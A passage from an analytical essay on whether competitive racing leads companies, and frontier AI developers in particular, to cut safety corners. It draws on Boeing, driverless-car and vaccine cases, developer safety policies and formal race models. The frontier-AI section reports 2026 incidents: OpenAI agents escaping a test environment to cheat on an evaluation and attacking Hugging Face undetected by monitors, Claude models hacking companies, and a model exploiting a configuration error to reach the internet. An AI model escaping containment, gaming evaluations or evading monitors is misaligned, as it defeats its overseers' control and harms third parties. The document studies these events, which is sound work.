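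Boeing's documents connect the training promise to the design. At a 2013 meeting, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more training and closer scrutiny. In March 2016, managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

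Managers also rejected a backup method of calculating airspeed, which Boeing already used on its 787, because of its cost and because it might have required simulator training. The committee thinks the backup could have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. It would probably have mattered less on the Ethiopian flight, where the pilots diagnosed the problem correctly but still could not save the plane.

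In 2012, Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from its plan for retesting the plane's electronics after changes. This looks like the most obvious corner-cutting, but it is harder to interpret because we can't tell from the number of hours whether the lost tests would have revealed the fault in MCAS, or whether Boeing would have kept them if Airbus had not launched the A320neo.

### Causes other than Airbus

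The House committee also blames Boeing's management and the FAA. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That calls for caution about how the report divides the blame, but less caution about the company emails and contract terms it draws on.

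The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Some of the employees working for the FAA knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. Strong enforcement seems to have protected safety when airlines began to compete on fares, but here the FAA depended on Boeing for much of its information. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had broken no certification rules, so stricter enforcement of the same rules might not have been enough.

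Current and former employees told the committee that Boeing began to put finance ahead of engineering after it merged with a competitor, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares, about 14 times the estimated cost of developing the MAX. It could therefore have afforded more testing and a second sensor.

Boeing designed the 787 before Airbus launched the A320neo, and the plane's problems suggest that some of these weaknesses came before that race. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery failures, and accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions and poor FAA oversight there too. But Boeing faced other competition from Airbus at the time, so the 787 doesn't show how Boeing would have behaved without a rival.

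Airbus was in the same race, and no A320neo had suffered a fatal crash by the time the committee reported in 2020. Racing alone was therefore not enough to cause a disaster. But Airbus was not necessarily more careful. It had moved first, on its own timetable, and its plane stood higher off the ground, which left more room for large engines under the wings.

Rivalry with Airbus best explains why Boeing wanted an updated 737 quickly, while management and weak oversight explain why Boeing relied on a single sensor and told pilots so little. If Airbus had not launched the A320neo, Boeing might have built a new plane that did not need MCAS. But the same managers and regulator would have been responsible for that plane's safety, and it could have had different faults.

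### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are a closer comparison with frontier AI, because companies were racing to launch an AI product that could physically hurt people. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

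Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for such people, and drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber later told the NTSB that its updated software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. So the problem could be solved, but this doesn't show why Uber tested on public roads before solving it.

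The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Investigators found that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

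Uber had removed two safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it, and about five months before the crash it had finished cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person's main job was to record data on a laptop, so Uber could argue that a new tablet had made the job unnecessary. But a second person might have noticed that the driver was not watching the road. Uber had reason to worry about distracted drivers, since it had caught 18 breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

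Uber said that using single drivers allowed it to run more test cars. A company would want more testing from the same staff whether or not it had a rival. In November 2017, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, announced that its cars were driving near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Uber had already begun using single drivers, so the announcement can't have prompted the change, although Uber may have known earlier that it was behind. Uber's driverless-car unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. The crash is strong evidence that Uber managed safety poorly, but much weaker evidence that a rival caused it to do so.

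The Cruise accident is an even less certain example of corner-cutting. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise called its car's first impact with her unavoidable. The car then misread the crash as a side collision and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. This was a serious software failure, but it doesn't by itself show that Cruise skipped a test.

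Fortune (2024) reported that regulators also accused Cruise of withholding important details afterward, and that California withdrew its operating permit before the end of the month. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that a law firm paid by Cruise found that executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators, and that General Motors blamed poor leadership. Dan Luu, who published an abridged version of the law firm's report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry. If so, industry habits may explain Cruise's conduct better than a race does.

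Waymo and Cruise were competing in San Francisco, where California allowed both companies in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides at any hour. Waymo went on to expand, while General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. This is the company's own figure, and it compares Waymo with human drivers rather than with Cruise, but it is still evidence against the idea that a race forces every competitor to be dangerous. It doesn't show that competition made Waymo careful, because Waymo had also started years earlier than Cruise and had a very rich parent company.

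A short record without a fatal crash would be much weaker evidence about safety. The US has about 1.3 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A company whose cars were five times as deadly would still have roughly an even chance of completing 10 million miles without a death. A developer that has had no accidents early in a race may have been lucky.

### A fast race that kept its final trials

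Companies developed Covid-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, and the leading Western developers still completed their most important tests. In September 2020, the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly promised not to seek approval until a large final-stage trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna's about 30,000. The FDA authorised both vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

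The companies saved much of the time by overlapping stages of research and by making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If a trial had failed, they would have thrown the doses away. This increased the financial risk, much of which governments carried, but it did not require anyone to take an untested vaccine.

Safety checks did delay some vaccine developers. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a participant fell ill, and its US trial stayed closed for more than six weeks while Pfizer and Moderna continued theirs. According to the corner-cutting argument, a company in that position will be tempted to keep its trials running.

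The vaccine makers' pledge is weak evidence that voluntary promises can restrain a race, because companies could not sell a vaccine in the US without the FDA's permission. In October 2020, the FDA told them it expected at least half of the participants in a final trial to have been followed for two months after their last dose. Companies also had commercial reasons to be cautious. Many people feared that political pressure before the US election would produce a rushed vaccine, and a company that confirmed their fears might have struggled to find willing patients. Coming second still paid well, because governments had ordered vaccines from several makers.

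Russia's regulator approved the Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its large final trial had begun. The developers later reported that it was about 92% effective. A list of disasters would leave this case out, even though the vaccine was approved before a major safety test. Studying only accidents can therefore hide corner-cutting as well as exaggerate it, because a developer that skips a test and gets lucky never faces an inquiry. Having a regulator is also not enough to prevent corner-cutting if the government that controls it wants to win the race, as Russia's did.

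### How a rival's move reaches an engineer

The 737 MAX is the only one of these cases with a documented path from a rival's launch to a particular safety decision. Several people along that path had little reason to think about Airbus. Both of the programme's top managers told the House committee that they had been largely unaware of the Southwest contract. The competition affected the engineers through a design rule that pilots must not need simulator training, which the 737's chief technical pilot listed among the programme's "Ground Rules" in 2013.

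An engineer could apply that rule without feeling any rivalry. In 2014, an employee worried that adding new cockpit alerts might require more training, which would have "very severe consequences" for the programme. If a researcher had asked whether Airbus was making Boeing less safe, the employee might honestly have said no. Searching for emails that mention a competitor would therefore miss some of its influence. Contract penalties, launch targets, limits on testing and managers' reasons for setting them are better evidence.

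Rewards made the rule stronger. In September 2016, a month after the FAA provisionally accepted the computer course, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop it. It also gave the programme's chief engineer company stock, which he told the committee was in appreciation of his work on the MAX. An employee who argued for simulators would have been opposing work that had won colleagues an award.

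The rule also outlasted the decision that produced it. In June 2017, after the FAA had certified the MAX, the chief technical pilot complained in a message that Lion Air might want simulator training, "maybe because of their own stupidity". Later that year, he boasted that talking airlines out of the training saved Boeing a great deal of money. A Lion Air MAX crashed 16 months after the first message. By 2017, a truce with Airbus would probably not have brought the training back, because Boeing had already designed the plane so that pilots wouldn't need it and had promised this to customers.

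## What frontier AI developers have done under competition

Boeing's documents link Airbus's launch to the missing simulator training. To make the same case against a frontier AI developer, we would need evidence that a rival led it to drop or shorten safety work that it had good reason to think useful. Evidence of this kind comes in three grades:

- **Stated motive:** the company or one of its executives gives rivals as a reason for a change.
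- **Matching sequence:** a rival makes a move, and the company then changes its safety work.
- **Measured effect:** somebody compares what the company did with a sound estimate of what it would have done without the rival.

Companies choose which motives to state. They may blame their rivals because that seems more respectable than admitting they just want revenue sooner, or they may hide a real fear of their rivals from investors.

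AI companies release products so often that it is easy to find a cut in safety testing that came soon after a rival's release. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each releases a major model every eight weeks, on unrelated dates. On any given day, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them has released a model in the past two weeks (1 − 0.75⁴). Most of the company's cuts in safety testing would then come within two weeks of a rival's release, even if it never reacted to its rivals.

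So far, the public evidence about frontier developers consists of stated motives and matching sequences. Nobody has published a measured effect.

### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary set of rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a version with two levels of danger. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

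The update included a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

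There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing to provide it, and still loses customers. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would set the minimum safeguards for all of them. Each could judge that its own adjustment added little to the overall risk, although several together might add a lot.

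The clause counts as a stated motive, and it is unusual because OpenAI wrote it down in advance. It shows that the company was willing to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival, but not that it did. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, and in its August 2026 account of its safeguards it described stricter ones and mentioned no rival.

The rest of the update did not weaken OpenAI's framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the new version "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it covers the risk that OpenAI's own models misbehave inside the company. It also calls the new version "totally inadequate" and objects that the framework does not say how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works.

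The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI says it changed its tests because it can now improve a model without a major new training run, and so releases improvements more often. It says it has built automated tests that can keep up with these releases, alongside slower examinations by experts.

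Whether this was corner-cutting depends on what the shorter reviews could still detect. If a model is a small improvement on one that OpenAI has already examined, a few days of automated tests might reveal as much as several weeks once did. But automated tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, and experts may need time to find the others. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and if it did so to keep up with rivals, competition shortened the reviews indirectly, much as Boeing's engineers followed a training rule without thinking about Airbus. The evidence is at best a matching sequence, since it doesn't show which tests OpenAI had planned or whether a rival's launch made it drop any.

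OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. According to Fortune, this made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI said the framework should cover only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm be sudden or impossible to repair. It planned to address persuasion through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. There is no sign that a rival caused this change, though critics can argue that it was a mistake.

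### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each level required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the think tank GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, it replaced this promise with more flexible plans.

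Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

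An executive stated this motive and it also appears in an official document, which is strong evidence that rivals influenced the decision. But Anthropic was responding to what it expected rivals to do, and it changed a promise about future pauses. It did not announce that it was skipping a particular test or cancelling a pause that was due.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too, including that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

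Another reason was that some of the required safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting models from theft by the most capable governments. RAND described the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A company without rivals would probably also have rewritten a rule it could not meet, but it could have waited longer first without being overtaken.

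Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules. It said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The new version adds requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, grade its progress towards public safety goals, and in some circumstances let outside experts review its reasoning.

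Appendix A of the policy makes some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
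| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one linked to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

Neither promise to delay applies when a developer is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when such a promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but that leaves it free not to pause. The promise in the first row puts into writing the hope that a leading developer will use its lead to improve safety, but it applies only while the developer has that lead.

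Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. That gives it some freedom to decide that a rival is too close for it to delay. But under the last row, competition could improve safety, because a rival that invents a better safeguard would push Anthropic to adopt it.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for that test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. Later that month, Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked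 three companies during testing. Those models had been running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

A developer can have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test, because a model trained or filtered to refuse requests for cyberattacks won't reveal how well it could carry one out. But this doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely enough to notice the escape. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that switched-off safeguards and too little adversarial testing were potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but didn't name a specific one. The companies may have been too rushed to monitor their tests properly, or they may have underestimated their models. No published evidence connects either company's lapse to a rival's move, so these incidents don't reach even the lowest grade of evidence that competition caused corner-cutting.

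OpenAI then slowed down after it determined on August 7 that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models learn from rewards for good results. On August 18, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. A significant number of other tasks involving Astra also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems,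 and the company said it was moving safety research first.

OpenAI also began to monitor all reinforcement learning of its more capable models and all tests in which they use tools. Before the incident, it had monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest. Detectors now check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm.

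OpenAI estimates that monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. With a fixed budget, a company that monitors everything could therefore run about 17% less work than one that monitors nothing (1 − 1/1.2), which gives a rough idea of how much a developer could gain by skipping monitoring.

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Six months later, OpenAI slowed down on its own, which it said greatly set back its research. Competition therefore does not always prevent a frontier developer from stopping for a few weeks.

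The pause is weaker evidence that competition has little effect on caution. OpenAI stopped after a very public failure, and its 2025 rules already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. It might also have stopped for longer without rivals. In its statement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its research. Chief executive Sam Altman similarly wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to SmarterX.

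Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some of its training by early September. When Guidant recalled its defibrillators, its rivals used the time to get ahead. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, instead stopped some of its own work within weeks, which should have reduced what OpenAI lost by pausing. But each company had its own incidents to deal with, so Anthropic may not have been responding to OpenAI's decision.

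OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 24. All these pauses followed failures the companies had already discovered, so they show that developers will stop after something goes wrong, but not how much delay they will accept to prevent the first failure.

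### The calls to slow down

On September 12, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, starting with an essay by Amodei (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). More than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a statement in favour of slowing down.

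Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. A leading company might welcome a slowdown because it would make the lead easier to keep. A company that is behind, as Karpf says OpenAI was, could also welcome one if it expected the leader to give up more, which might explain why Altman agreed. Almost any company can find some commercial reason to support a joint slowdown, so companies' actions are better evidence than their statements.

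Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to only one without waiting for others, which was to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check that the company kept its safety promises. The other steps were agreements among companies in democratic countries and agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei made clear that a slower pace did not mean halting training, so OpenAI did not break with the proposal by restarting in October.

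Other measures followed within days. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that OpenAI was backing a bill to make outside evaluators compulsory. Elon Musk wanted rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, to test each other's models before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a body to set industry standards, but those talks had begun before the calls to slow down and grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Here too, the order of events can mislead, by making the September statements seem to have caused talks that were already under way.

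In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. He proposed laws that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the proposals voluntarily. He also said the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

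Letting evaluators in does not by itself slow development, and the commercial pressure remained. Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they would have to justify with better and better models. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he would not slow AI down.

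### Companies that trail

If falling behind makes developers less careful, trailing companies should test less, publish less detailed safety reports and release riskier models. A simple comparison of their reports with the leaders' would be hard to interpret, however. A larger company can afford more people to write reports. A developer that looks for problems and reports them will also seem more dangerous than one that does neither, as with recalls of generic drugs. And a developer may be ahead because it cut its tests, as unsafe players pulled ahead in the AI-race experiment.

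By Karpf's account, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in the summer of 2026, at least commercially. OpenAI's incidents were worse, which fits the idea that laggards take bigger risks, but this comparison covers only two companies and the judgement of severity comes from Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Both companies had tested dangerous abilities without their usual monitoring, and both disclosed what had happened and paused some training. If being behind had been the main cause of the lapse in monitoring, Anthropic should have avoided it.

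A trailing developer can also release its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. Free or cheap weights can attract users who wouldn't pay for a second-best product. But the developer can no longer switch the model off or see how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. A release is not in itself evidence of corner-cutting, because some developers would release weights even without rivals, since they believe in open research, and some customers consider these models safer, according to Mills.

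Even if their makers are sincere, open-weight models could put pressure on other developers to cut corners on safety. Mills reports that frontier developers have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. Safeguards can make customers more likely to leave. According to a report that Gioino links to, Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-source AI while it was under attack because the guardrails on American models were hampering its defence. Losing a user with a legitimate purpose gives the American developers a reason to loosen their safeguards, but also a reason to make them more precise, so that they block attackers and not defenders.

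### Competing to be safer

Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Some companies also adopted filters similar to Anthropic's against biological weapons. Like the sequences of events that suggest corner-cutting, this one doesn't establish cause. All three companies were watching the same technology improve and facing the same public worries, so the others might have written similar policies anyway.

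Amodei describes how one company's responsible practices could spread to others through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible, because skilled engineers can judge a developer's safety work far better than its customers can. If companies compete for these engineers, it matters less that customers can't judge safety well. But Amodei is relying on personal experience and has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which would mislead other companies about what recruits value.

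A race to the top on safety can also speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence on others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and that even the best current practices fall far short of what is needed. Total risk could then rise even if every model were better tested, if developers reached dangerous abilities before anyone knew how to control them.

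The companies have been fairly open about their incidents. OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack within about five weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure, whereas Merck kept its Vioxx results from the public for years. But OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet once Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack. Anthropic's disclosure soon afterwards may have been a response to OpenAI's. If Anthropic checked its own tests because it had learned that such escapes were possible, it was learning from OpenAI's incident rather than racing.

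Outsiders still depend heavily on what the companies tell them. Chan told reporters that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models", and suspects that the tests published before a release may not reflect how the companies use their models internally. Embedded evaluators could correct some of this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Companies would also need a duty to fix the faults and clear rules about who is responsible. Nuclear inspectors could shut down an unsafe plant. If an evaluator can only publish criticism, the developer may lose some customers or recruits but can still decide that an early release is worth it.

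### Why rivalry is hard to separate from other causes

Frontier models become more capable every few months, which changes how much safety work they need. A company that always spends four weeks on tests will become less safe if its models become more dangerous, even though it has cut nothing. A researcher who measured only the remaining risk might blame competition for a decline in safety that came from progress in capabilities. Progress can also lead companies to do more safety work, as when OpenAI tightened its monitoring because of Astra. Competition also speeds up progress, so adjusting for capability could hide part of competition's effect on safety.

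A safety failure that looks like the result of haste can come from inexperience. Nobody had run agents as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face for long enough to know how they might escape. The configuration error behind OpenAI's second pause might have come from an overworked engineer trying to beat a rival or from an unhurried one building an unfamiliar system, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the error alone.

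Governments encourage both caution and speed. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. A researcher who saw several companies publish such documents in the same year might mistake compliance with the same laws for competition on safety. The US government's emphasis on winning the AI race could also have encouraged companies to hurry, regardless of what their rivals did. Anthropic cited both the political climate and the difficulty of acting alone when explaining its new policy, but did not say how much each had contributed.

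Even without rivals, an AI developer would want to recover what it had spent on computers, and one about to sell shares would want an impressive new model. Safety tests would still delay revenue. Competition adds only the risk of losing customers and investors to another company during the delay, and no developer has published an estimate of that loss.

Researchers who studied the Final Rule could compare drug companies with universities, which ran similar trials but had less to fear from competitors. Frontier AI has no such comparison group, because every company training the most capable models has several rivals, and all of them learn about a new launch or a serious incident at almost the same time.

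Embedded evaluators could make a better comparison possible by recording every test a company planned for a model and which ones it completed before release. Researchers could then check whether companies dropped more planned tests when a rival launched unexpectedly during testing. The plans would show roughly what the companies would have done without that launch, although a company that had learned to expect surprise launches might plan fewer tests from the start.

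## How far the findings carry over to frontier AI

A finding from another industry applies to frontier AI only if the mechanism that produced it is also at work there (premise 5). Similarity between the industries is a poor guide to whether it is. Drug companies resemble AI developers in spending heavily on research and selling products that can hurt people. But drug companies waited after the Final Rule to avoid paying for hopeless trials, and an AI developer about to launch has little such cost left to avoid. Structural biology is very different from the AI industry, yet a biologist who stops refining a protein model for fear of being scooped faces much the same choice as a developer deciding whether to run another week of tests.

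A mechanism can also be present but too weak to matter. Formal models help by showing which conditions would change the result. But they are deductions from assumptions, and nobody has observed the races they describe.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

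Teams also have a level of enmity, e. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its level of safety is

s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster. This supports the hope that a lead makes a developer more careful, but the leader spends its whole lead on safety only because the rules give it nothing for winning by a wider margin. A real company could earn more by launching sooner.

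The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race in which enmity is 1 and skill can be worth up to twice as much as dropping every precaution (μ = 2).

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams, more information and more enmity each make this race more dangerous. If two teams know each other's skill, halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

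### When a disaster would ruin everyone

An AI catastrophe could destroy both the company that caused it and its rivals, but that risk may not be enough to make them careful. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each firm puts a larger share into speed when it has more rivals. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

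Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, that a catastrophe costs every firm 150, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 25 by building AGI, so it would not try. But if a rival is going to build it, a firm that stays out expects to lose 75. If the firm joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 50. It would join even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 62%.

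*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result and calls these conditions the "suicide region". In this region, firms invest and launch as fast as they can even though they expect a loss.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful because the two firms in their model can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace whatever the firms do. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, and would end both firms' profits for good.

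For example, suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 15%, and that safety advances half as fast as AI can. If both firms race, their profits grow at 5% a year. If both slow down to the pace of safety, profits grow at 2.5%. The table shows the model's results for firms that start level with each other and with safety.

| Yearly rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | What the firms do |
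|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Both race |
| 2.5% to 10% | Both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Both can slow down, and racing regardless of the danger no longer pays |

Below 2.5%, the extra growth from racing is worth the risk even to the two firms together. The 10% limit applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. Slowing to half speed would lose that firm half of the 20% growth, so it slows down only if the danger would do it more harm than that. Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by doing so alone. An understanding between them could therefore be enough without a law, if each can see what the other does.

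If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader in this model may keep racing even when the danger is high, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

A developer might hurry to profit sooner, to beat its rivals, or because others bear much of the danger it adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculated how much each reason contributes in a simulated race between three developers. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The developers take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint profit.

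Gan calculates how much another month of delay would have to reduce the industry's cumulative hazard before a racing developer would accept it. Cumulative hazard is a running total of risk, and a total of H means that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A racing developer would insist on a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience for profit, 0.005 from the developer counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize. Three developers acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025.

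The next table shows what happens when one reason is missing. Research share is the fraction of each developer's computing power used to make AI more capable.

| Simulated industry | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Developers race but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for everyone | 0.06% | 6% |

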